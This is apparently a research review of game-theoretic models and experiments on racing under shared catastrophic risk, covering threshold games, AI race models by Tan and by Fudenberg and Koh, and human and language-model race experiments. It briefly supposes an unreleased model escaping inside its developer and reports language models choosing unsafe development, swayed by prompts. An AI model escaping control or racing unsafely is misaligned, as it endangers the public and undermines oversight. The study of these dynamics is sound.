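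Other experiments have found that uncertainty about the threshold can help cooperation. Dannenberg and colleagues cite one by McBride in which it could help when the public good was valuable enough, as his theory predicts. In another, uncertainty helped when the expected threshold was high and hurt when it was low. A third found moderate uncertainty beneficial and high uncertainty harmful. The evidence on unknown odds is also mixed. Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024), in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, mention one study in which groups did better when they knew the odds and another that found no significant difference. Doubt about the threshold therefore does not always prevent cooperation. Cooperation fails most clearly when the range of possible thresholds is wide and one player's effort hardly changes the risk.

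### Early warnings

Uncertainty about a threshold may shrink as people get closer to it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning can still help a group succeed after it has started playing without knowing where the threshold is. They had 240 people at the University of Western Australia play a version of the six-player game. Each player had 40 Australian dollars, players made proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6, and failure carried a 90 per cent loss.

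Ten groups knew from the beginning that the threshold was $120. The other 30 knew only that it was between zero and $240. In round 6, ten of these 30 unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and another ten learned that it was between $108 and $132. The last ten received no further information.

| Condition | Mean total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
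|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| Uncertain, no warning | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| Vague warning | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| Precise warning | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The vague warning made no significant difference. The precise one led to an immediate jump in payments, and over the last five rounds the groups that received it paid significantly more than groups without a warning. The number of groups that reached $120 rose from 3 of 10 to 7 of 10, but neither this increase nor the increase in the average chance of avoiding the catastrophe was statistically significant. Hurlstone and colleagues think more groups would have made the difference significant. That is plausible, since payments clearly rose, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

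Even after the precise warning, only 2 of the 10 groups reached the $132 that guaranteed safety. If a group stops at $120, with each player having paid $20, it has a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and each player can expect to take home $11. If everyone paid another $2, they would all be safe and take home $18. But a player who paid the extra $2 alone would raise their expected earnings by only 25 cents. The players also seem to have treated $120 as a natural target, because it was the midpoint of every range and meant paying $2 a round.

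This habit would be worrying among AI developers. A warning that dangerous capabilities will probably appear at a certain level could encourage them to stop at that level rather than well before it, as a cautious group would.

The groups without a warning avoided the catastrophe far more often than the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments that faced a wide range of possible thresholds, whose chance of avoiding it was close to zero. Hurlstone and colleagues take this to mean that uncertainty does less damage when players can respond to each other over several rounds. But much of the gap is explained by where the ranges start. When the range starts at zero, every dollar contributed raises the chance of safety, so a total of $101 out of $240 gives a 42 per cent chance. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a group that contributes only 100 units still has no chance of safety.

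What counts as a precise estimate also differs between the two experiments. The range of 145 to 155 spanned about 7 per cent of the expected threshold. The precise warning left a range of $24, or 20 per cent, and came halfway through the game. For AI, a comparable warning would have to identify the dangerous level of capability to within a fifth while developers still had time to stop. The players could also trust the announcement completely, whereas developers would first have to agree that the warning was correct. Those with the most to gain from continuing would have a reason to dispute it.

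### Students, small stakes and few groups

In 92 of the studies that Martin and colleagues reviewed, all the players were students. Students may behave differently from executives or ministers, who answer to shareholders or voters and have staff to work out their options. Wang and colleagues got similar results with volunteers from many countries, which suggests that the effect of communication doesn't depend on one national culture, but their results can't show how organisations would behave.

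The stakes are also tiny compared with those in AI. Dannenberg and colleagues' players earned about €13 on average, and the worst outcome for any of them was going home with very little. Small sums are not a problem in principle, because only the ratio between the loss and the sacrifice that effort requires matters in the threshold model. But if a real catastrophe is hundreds of times worse than the sacrifice that restraint requires, developers could tolerate much more uncertainty than these students before cooperation broke down, and the experiments may be too pessimistic in that respect. They may be too optimistic in another, since people may be more willing to risk a few euros for strangers than to risk a company. Martin and colleagues cite two studies in which cooperation in a game poorly predicted whether the same people would pay for real cuts in emissions.

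Martin and colleagues also point out that in most games players give money, while much of climate policy requires people to stop doing something profitable. Restraint in AI also means forgoing a gain. Most games start with no history of cooperation or conflict, whereas AI developers are already competing. The forced opening rounds in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment and the late warnings in Hurlstone and colleagues' are partial exceptions.

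Sample sizes are a more serious weakness than they appear, because members of a group influence each other, so each group counts as one observation. An experiment with 240 people in groups of six has only ten groups in each of four conditions. With so few, even a rise from 3 successes to 8 would fail the usual test of significance. The effects of pledges, inequality and precise warnings therefore remain doubtful. The effect of a wide threshold range is much too large to be due to chance, since 18 of Barrett and Dannenberg's 20 groups with a known threshold avoided the catastrophe and none of the 20 with an unknown one did. But the Magdeburg experiments all used the same laboratory and had Astrid Dannenberg as an author, so Hurlstone and colleagues' results from Australia are a valuable independent check.

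### Adding competition

Like the climate models behind them, most of these games have no prize for finishing ahead of the others. Mokos and colleagues added some competition in an experiment with 288 people in 48 groups of six. Each player started with the equivalent of about €8, and each group's target was to collect half of its members' combined money. In the ordinary version, members of a group that missed the target lost half of the money they had left. In the competitive version, if the group missed the target, the two players with the most money left kept 90 per cent of it, the next two kept 50 per cent and the last two kept only 10 per cent, so players who had contributed more than the others stood to lose a larger share.

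A selfish player would rather pay nothing and cause the group to fail, keeping 90 per cent of the original money, than pay a fair share in a successful group and keep half. Because ties counted in the players' favour, all six would have kept 90 per cent if nobody had paid. This makes the game a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, although the researchers didn't draw attention to the rule about ties.

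The players mostly ignored these incentives. Only 6 of 144 paid nothing throughout, the same number as in the version without competition. Competitive groups reached the target less often, but the difference was not significant. Half of the players first had to earn their money by counting zeros in a grid, and they cooperated more than those who were given it. This partly answers the objection that people in experiments are generous only because the money is a gift.

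However, players here compete to be better protected after a disaster, and nobody wins if the group prevents it. A developer in the AI race hopes for a prize that it can enjoy only if the disaster doesn't happen. Janssen and colleagues' online game *Port of Mars* comes closer to this. Five players run a settlement on Mars whose shared systems start with 100 points of health and lose 25 every round, and more when unforeseeable accidents occur. Each player has ten units of time per round to spend on repairs or personal achievements. Repairing ordinary wear takes half of the group's time. If the systems' health falls to zero, everyone loses. If the settlement survives, the player with the most achievements wins. High scorers advanced in a tournament with a $1,000 prize.

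Of the 41 groups of students who played the tournament's opening round, 15 survived. Another 15 never fully replaced the health their settlement lost in a round. Players could chat throughout, and surviving groups sent about 10 per cent more messages. Their members also tended to care somewhat more about other people's gains. But within the surviving groups, the winners tended to be the more self-interested players, so the tournament rewarded people who relied on others to keep the settlement alive.

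Janssen and colleagues didn't run a version without a winner, so their results can't show how many of the 26 collapses were due to the competition. The results do show that people may not do enough to survive even when the prize depends on everyone's survival and they can see the danger growing and talk about it as they play.

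## Whether a larger shared catastrophe slows a race

Like *Port of Mars*, two recent economic models of AI development combine a prize with a danger to everyone, but they differ on whether a greater danger would slow the race. In David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), rivals deploy AGI at the same point however bad a catastrophe would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), rivals can hold back once the risk is high enough.

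### A race to deploy first

Tan imagines two states developing AGI in a race that ends when one of them deploys it. That state becomes the leader and the other the follower. AGI is worth V, and deploying it costs the leader I. It works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. If it is safe, the follower receives a share f of its value. The payoffs are:

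- Leader: (1 − f)sV − (1 − s)D − I
- Follower: fsV − (1 − s)D

Tan expects f to be close to zero, because AGI would let the winner dominate its rival militarily and economically.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − s)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two payoffs. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. If the follower gets nothing, leading is better whenever V is greater than I/s.

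A state that considered only whether deployment was worthwhile for itself would wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − s)D)/s. Someone acting for both states would count D twice and wait until V exceeded (I + 2(1 − s)D)/s. The next table shows these values for I = 1, s = 0.8 and f = 0.

| D | Rivals deploy once V passes | Deployment pays for the leader once V passes | Deployment pays for both states together once V passes |
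|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 21.25 |
| 400 | 1.25 | 101.25 | 201.25 |

In Tan's "suicide region", between the second and third columns, a state deploys AGI even though it expects a net loss from doing so. If V = 5 and D = 40, the leader expects −5 and the follower −8. Raising D to 400 lowers these payoffs to −77 and −80, but leading is still better by 3.

States deploy at 1.25 in every row. The region widens as D grows only because AGI has to be worth more before deploying it stops being a mistake.

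### What happens if both wait

The follower's payoff is what a state gets when its rival deploys, so Tan's comparison deliberately leaves out the case where neither deploys. Abraham and colleagues study states that are deciding whether to start a race, whereas Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. Under that assumption, a state that holds back doesn't lower the risk, because its rival deploys anyway. The same assumption removed the loss from the two-developer example in which a second racer added no danger.

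Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much this matters. A nuclear war would also be a shared catastrophe, but waiting can prevent it. A state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. If s is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, striking is worthwhile only when V exceeds (I + (1 − s)D)/s. The table's third column uses this formula, and its values rise with D.

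Now suppose there is a probability p that the rival won't deploy AGI at all if a state waits, and that both states then get zero. With f = 0, deploying is better than waiting only if

sV − I > p(1 − s)D

The size of the catastrophe, D, affects a state's decision unless p, the probability it assigns to its rival waiting, is zero. With V = 5 and D = 40, a state should wait if it is more than 37.5 per cent sure that its rival will also wait. With D = 400, it needs to be only 3.75 per cent sure. A larger catastrophe therefore makes waiting easier to justify, and Tan's own payoffs produce an assurance game inside the suicide region once mutual waiting is possible.

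Waiting together could also be worth more than zero. Tan assumes that s rises with time spent on safety research, following s = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.1 a month, AGI is about 80 per cent likely to be safe after 16 months and 95 per cent after 30. With V = 5 and D = 40, the leader could then expect a gain of about 1.75 instead of a loss of 5.

It is doubtful, however, that both states would wait, because V tends to grow as the technology improves. With s still at 0.8 and D = 40, a state gains from deploying once V passes 11.25, even if its rival would have waited forever. Each state can foresee this and will want to deploy just before the other does. That gives the other a reason to deploy earlier still, and so on back to the point where V is only 1.25 and leading is no better than following. Economists' models of pre-emption often work this way. To avoid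 this outcome, the states need a way to stop each other from deploying, or a smaller reward for being first.

### Liability, prize-sharing and warning shots

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes two ways to change them.

Private liability would make the leader pay a penalty that the follower doesn't, so the cost wouldn't cancel out between them. The developer would put up money before deployment, through a catastrophe bond or an account held by an independent custodian. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D for unsafe AGI would make rivals wait until deployment benefited them jointly. With D = 40, a penalty of 80 raises the point of deployment from 1.25 to 21.25.

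Tan concedes that no one could put up twice the cost of global ruin, so 2D is a realistic target only for disasters that people would survive. A smaller penalty would still delay deployment somewhat. Nobody could collect the money after an extinction either, so Tan would have developers forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. This lowers the amount required, because 2D assumes that the leader pays only if its AGI is unsafe, which has a 20 per cent chance in the example. A certain loss of 16 deters as much as a 20 per cent chance of losing 80. Tan's players are also states, and there is no higher authority to hold their money.

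Prize-sharing works by raising f. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a promise to redistribute part of the gains from AGI. Rivals then deploy once V passes I/((1 − 2f)s). To delay deployment until it benefits both states together, the follower's share has to be

f = (1 − s)D / (I + 2(1 − s)D)

This share is 47 per cent when D = 40 and nearly 50 per cent when D = 400. Smaller shares have much less effect. Promising the follower 25 per cent raises the point of deployment only from 1.25 to 2.5. At 50 per cent nobody wants to deploy first, because the leader would bear the whole cost of deployment and get only half the benefit.

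A windfall clause is hard to enforce. If AGI gives the winner complete dominance, the winner can refuse to share and the loser can do nothing about it. The clause is more credible when the winner still needs something from the loser, but then the race was less winner-take-all to begin with.

Tan also considers monitoring. A leader with proof that its rival is years away from AGI could take its time, but a laggard with proof that its rival is about to succeed might be provoked into deploying an unsafe system first. Tan therefore wants to combine verification with prize-sharing.

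Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster wouldn't frighten developers into cooperating unless it led to liability or prize-sharing, though many people hope it would serve as a warning. If the disaster only raises their estimates of D, the increase cancels out, just as D itself does. A higher D could even speed up the race if each state considers itself more careful than its rival. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI would have an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's a 70 per cent chance. Leading then adds a benefit of 0.1 × D, which Tan calls the saviour premium. With V = 5, this premium raises the advantage of leading from 3 to 7 if D = 40, and to 43 if D = 400.

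Besides raising D, a warning shot might convince both states that AGI is less likely to be safe. That would lower s, which doesn't cancel because a state collects the prize only if its AGI works. If s fell from 0.8 to 0.4, rivals would deploy at 2.5 instead of 1.25, a small change in the right direction. A disaster that frightened both governments might also make each more confident that the other would stop. That would raise p, and the size of the catastrophe would begin to matter.

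### Two firms that can change speed

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can choose any development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety also advances, at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1, as researchers learn more about alignment or institutions become better prepared. A firm whose capability is level with safety can keep the two level by developing at speed g, which is called pacing.

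The danger depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while its capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level there is a risk of disaster, which may start with a jump and may increase as the gap between capability and safety widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever.

If a firm has capability A and its rival has capability B, its profit at that moment is

e^(αA − βB)

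Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that advances by 0.1 raises its profit by 22 per cent, while an equal advance by its rival lowers the firm's profit by about 10 per cent. If both advance by 0.1, each earns about 11 per cent more. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is greater than β, so firms always profit from advancing together if they avoid disaster.

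The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which an endless race that starts level with safety would be worth as much to a firm as the race with its actual hazard.

### When the firms race and when they pace

The outcome depends on how the effective hazard compares with two gains in growth. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and this is worth the risk to them when the effective hazard is lower than that gain. If the rival will race regardless, a leading firm that races instead of pacing raises its own growth by (1 − g)α. The rival's progress hurts it either way, so racing is its best reply when the effective hazard is below (1 − g)α.

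With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The following table shows the results of Fudenberg and Koh's formulas at three levels of effective hazard, with a discount rate of 3. Each payoff is a firm's expected discounted future profit per unit of profit it earns now. In the fourth column, a leader that is 0.1 ahead paces until its rival catches up, and then both race.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader slows alone | Equilibria |
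|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.389 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.340 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.322 | Pacing only |

At 0.3, the firms are in a deadlock: both prefer the race, and a promise to slow down would make both worse off. This is true only for the firms, which can lose no more than their future profits. People outside them could lose far more, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of those losses into account.

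The middle row is Fudenberg and Koh's example. The leader's capability starts at 0.20, level with safety, and its rival's starts at 0.10. If the leader alone slows down, it is safe until the rival catches up, but it loses its lead and then has to race anyway. Slowing down therefore gives it a slightly lower expected payoff, 0.3396 compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

The result changes if the rival also slows down once it has caught up. The leader's slowdown is then worth about 0.370. The rival behaves the same way until it catches up, whether or not it will then slow down, so the leader loses little by testing its intentions. The test is worthwhile if the leader is at least about 17 per cent sure that the rival will join the slowdown.

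The distance between the two cutoffs is (1 − g)β. If a rival's progress did not harm a firm's profits, β would be zero and the cutoffs would be the same. Rivalry creates the range of hazards in which two firms can race even though both would rather pace.

At 1.2, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. The rival adds no danger until it catches up, so the leader's restraint makes both of them safer for a while. But in Tan's model, restraint makes neither safer because the rival can deploy immediately.

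A hazard high enough to keep firms from crossing the safety level may not make them slow down after they have crossed it. Systems already above that level remain dangerous during a pause. If capability is far enough ahead, firms keep racing because they would give up too much growth, and still be exposed to the hazard, while waiting for safety to catch up.

### Safety progress, patience and the threat of a race

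Faster progress on safety makes pacing more attractive, because a firm that paces can then develop faster. If the hazard is constant above the safety level, raising the rate of safety progress, g, from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the first hazard cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 and the second from 1.0 to 0.4. A hazard of 0.45 therefore permits only racing when g is 0.5 and only pacing when g is 0.8.

However, safety research may not be enough to end a race. If the hazard grows in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because it keeps racing firms closer to the safety level. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing can remain an equilibrium in this case even when safety advances almost as fast as a firm can develop capability.

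Patience favours pacing for a different reason. If the hazard grows as capability pulls ahead, the worst dangers come late in a race, and patient firms give them more weight. If the hazard is constant, patience does not change the cutoffs.

Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, as in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game. The threat is credible only if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Above that level, a firm wouldn't want to carry out the threat, but it also has less need of one because pacing is attractive even against a racing rival. A credible threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing together to racing together.

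This works because a firm sees its rival's capability at once, so neither gets any time to race while the other holds back.

But cooperation between firms is not necessarily safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, if a firm's profits rise quickly enough with its own progress. An agreement to maximise the developers' profits could therefore involve risks that safe pacing would avoid.

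### Hidden capabilities

AI companies usually develop a model for some time before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, during which a new model earns nothing, poses no risk and is invisible to the rival. A firm that has agreed to pace can use the lag to race in secret. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g. The rival can start racing too, but it can't close the gap because neither firm can develop faster than full speed.

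For hazards between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Take the values from the table and a constant hazard above the safety level, and measure time in units in which a racing firm gains one unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives these limits:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Lead gained by racing in secret for that long |
|---|---|---|
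| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit | Not applicable |

When the lag is longer than the limit, firms gain by racing in secret and are in a prisoner's dilemma. In this model, cooperation can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. One way is to admit an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) that follows the work from inside the company. In the model, this shortens the lag, which would help most where the hazard is just above the lower cutoff, because even brief secrecy can ruin an agreement there.

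The assumption that an unreleased model is harmless may be wrong. If a model could escape or cause damage inside the company that built it, racing in secret would endanger everyone before a rival had time to respond. It would also endanger the company itself, which would make cheating less attractive than it appears in the table.

### Restraint that a rival doesn't notice

A lag can also hide that a firm has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh studied this problem in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two months before their paper on pacing. In the model, each of two firms develops at full speed until it stops, and it can't start again. The danger comes only from pushing the technology forward, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

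If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, there is a limit to how far they will go. A firm at that limit knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too. A higher hazard makes the firms stop earlier.

The result changes if a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the danger its rival creates. If the average delay is long enough, endless racing becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain to happen eventually. Equilibria in which both firms stop may still exist.

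In Fudenberg and Koh's example, however, endless racing is an equilibrium only if a rival takes at least 15 units of time, on average, to notice that a firm has stopped. Racing would bring disaster after one unit on average, so at that cutoff a firm that stops first has a 1 in 16 chance that its rival will notice before disaster strikes. Stopping is still as good as racing, because safety for both firms is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. If the hazard doubled, the cutoff would rise to 35 units.

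Firms may also doubt that their rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will never stop, whatever happens. Suppose a firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. With the numbers above, the effect of faster news is uneven:

- If the average delay is more than about 2.3 units, two rational firms can stop together on an agreed date, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous.
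- If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each prefers to wait for proof. Neither stops, and the race ends in disaster.
- If the delay is less than about 0.56 units, a firm can afford to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

Better monitoring can destroy one way of cooperating before it makes another possible. A partial improvement in verification could leave developers worse off if it tempts each to let the other go first.

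### Why the models disagree

In Tan's model, the rival is ready to deploy at once, so one state's restraint changes who causes the catastrophe but not whether it happens. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader's restraint delays the danger until the follower catches up, and the follower may then show restraint too. Tan assumes that a developer's own restraint removes no risk, an assumption Fudenberg and Koh do not make.

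Tan varies how severe a catastrophe is, while Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm always loses all its future profits in a catastrophe, so a disaster that bankrupts two companies and one that kills everybody have the same effect on the firms' choices. In Tan's model, a lower chance of safe AGI slightly delays deployment. Neither paper shows that firms would respond to the deaths of people outside the firms.

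The models also differ in the prize. Tan's follower loses everything at deployment and cannot respond, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's follower earns less but stays in business and can catch up. The threat to resume racing therefore deters a firm that wants to protect its future profits, but it would not deter a state that had already won complete dominance.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes an intermediate case. Each of three companies creates a third of the total hazard, so a company that slows down removes only some of the risk. In an illustrative calculation, the companies put half of their computing power into capability research and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one of them cuts its capability research almost to zero, the others reduce their share of computing power for it from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. A rule that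 made all three cut back equally would lower the risk to 6 per cent.

The same calculation shows that more danger can speed up a race. If safety research becomes a quarter less productive, the risk at the old speed rises from 75 to 86 per cent. Each month of delay now reduces the risk by less, so the companies have less reason to wait. They put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research, which raises the risk to 89 per cent. They also speed up if safety research becomes a quarter more productive, putting 61 per cent into capability research, because there is less danger for a delay to remove. Total risk is therefore a poor predictor of developers' speed.

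We can't tell which model is right from the fact that developers are racing, since racing is an equilibrium in Tan's model and over much of the range in Fudenberg and Koh's. Cases where a leading developer holds back a system would be more informative. If rivals repeatedly released equally capable systems on their old schedules, Tan's premise would look sound. If they slowed down after confirming that the leader had done so, Fudenberg and Koh's account would be more convincing. If a leader slowed down for safety reasons, rather than because of regulation or a shortage of chips, and didn't expect anyone to follow, that would be evidence of a hazard above Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff.

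Developers' reactions to an accident could also help test these models, but only if observers could tell what the developers had learned from it. Tan predicts no slowdown if developers learn only that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. Fudenberg and Koh predict that pacing becomes possible if developers conclude that a catastrophe is more likely than they thought and the hazard they perceive passes the lower cutoff. Developers could still keep racing until the perceived hazard passed the upper cutoff.

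The size of the lead also matters. If the next developer is a year behind, a pause by the leader gives safety researchers up to a year before anyone else reaches the same capability. With a lead of only two weeks, Tan's assumption that restraint removes no risk is nearly correct unless the rival also stops.

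## Experiments with people and language models in simulated AI races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and had them race as rival companies. The researchers promised the winner "technological supremacy" but didn't mention AI in the instructions.

### The rules and the payoffs

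In each round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. They also earn 1 point each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 points and the Safe player gets 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, there is a 20 per cent chance that it ends, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

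A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability rises with how often the winner chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. At the 60 per cent setting, a winner who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of a setback. Tied players face the same risk, but a player who finishes behind faces none.

Each round alone is a deadlock, but the risk of a setback can make the whole race a different game. If both players always choose Safe, each expects 50 points from the prize and 9 from the rounds, for a total of 59. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects 50 + 18 = 68 points multiplied by the chance of no setback. If one always chooses Unsafe and the other always chooses Safe, the Unsafe player expects 121.6 points multiplied by that chance, and the Safe player expects 5.4.

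| Maximum risk | Both Safe (R) | Both Unsafe (P) | Unsafe against Safe (T) | Safe against Unsafe (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 per cent, a range the experiment did not test. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player who had to keep to one choice throughout would need to be 68 per cent sure that their rival would play Safe before choosing Safe themselves. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, they would need to be only 3 per cent sure. If people reasoned this way, they should have chosen Safe much more often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent.

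Players can also change course during the race, so always choosing Safe is unwise. A lead of half a step is enough to win. In a nine-round race at the 90 per cent setting, a single Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, raising the expected payoff from 59 points to 99.4. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found only one equilibrium at 90 per cent: starting with Safe and then copying the rival's last move. At 10 and 60 per cent, the equilibrium strategies start with Unsafe.

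### What people did

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often at 90 per cent risk than at 60 per cent, and they expected people's attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, and their attitude to risk made no clear difference.

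The researchers then added the 10 per cent setting, where people chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference between settings was barely significant, and the groups were not closely matched. The settings ran in different months, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players at 10 per cent risk but only 23 per cent at 60 per cent risk. With controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the effect of the setting was no longer significant.

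After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one analysis, this made the odds of choosing Unsafe about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. People who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. But in the preregistered type of analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect of the rival's last move was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to race anyway.

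The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is just significant if the analysis includes each player's opening move (p = 0.048), but not if it leaves them out (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe, possibly because choosing Unsafe had put them ahead.

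Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment can't show how well such policies would work, since every pair competed for the same prize under the same rules.

### Language models in the same race

Both researchers also worked on a version with language models, published in August. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human players, with each model racing against a copy of itself. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe. The human figures leave out the first round.

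| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The other two models were more careful than people on average. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at 10 per cent risk and almost never at 90 per cent, so its average implies that it mostly chose Safe at 60 per cent too. These choices give the highest payoff at each risk level if both players make the same choice. Two copies of a model can reach that outcome more easily than two rival companies, which have no reason to expect each other to think alike.

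Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds played by people and models into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Opus 5 showed only two. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the human sample contains 340 different people and each model's sample consists of repeated runs of the same model.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Sonnet 5 did next, but it predicted little about GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on the gap between the players. Instructions had a much larger effect. Describing a company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious raised a model's share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If companies let AI agents make such decisions, the agents' instructions could influence those decisions more than the risks do.

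It isn't clear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues ran their detailed comprehension test only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It was correct 97 per cent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 per cent when updating the state of the race and 17 per cent when calculating expected payoffs. A stronger model such as Opus 5 might do much better.

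Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played races with three, four and five players.

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% Unsafe | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% Unsafe | 87.0% | 84.0% |

There is no steady trend, and the incentives change with the number of players. In every version, the players divide 4 points per round in proportion to their speed, and each Safe player loses 1 point. With five players, universal Safe play gives each a net loss of 0.2 points a round and an expected total of 18.2 points over the race. Universal Unsafe play yields 27.2 points each before accounting for the risk of a setback. Universal Safe play therefore has the higher expected score only when the maximum risk is above 33 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for two players.

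Given no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 per cent of decisions when leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when last. When the executive was described as risk-seeking, the figures were 63 and 50 per cent. As with people, a player who often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead, so these figures don't show how position affects choices.

### Role-playing the race

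Role-playing games, an older kind of simulation, give players much more freedom. In Intelligence Rising, teams represent the United States, China and large technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others are doing, and it can keep its choices secret. A facilitator decides the results, partly by rolling dice. Each team can win, but some outcomes are shared catastrophes in which everyone loses.

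Players agreed to slow down or develop advanced AI jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one party with a large research programme was cheating. In almost every game, the facilitator also asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait. No team delayed because of immediate safety concerns, although players in some games had paused development earlier. In quite a few games, the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader to stop it finishing, which is the danger of war that Katzke and Futerman describe.

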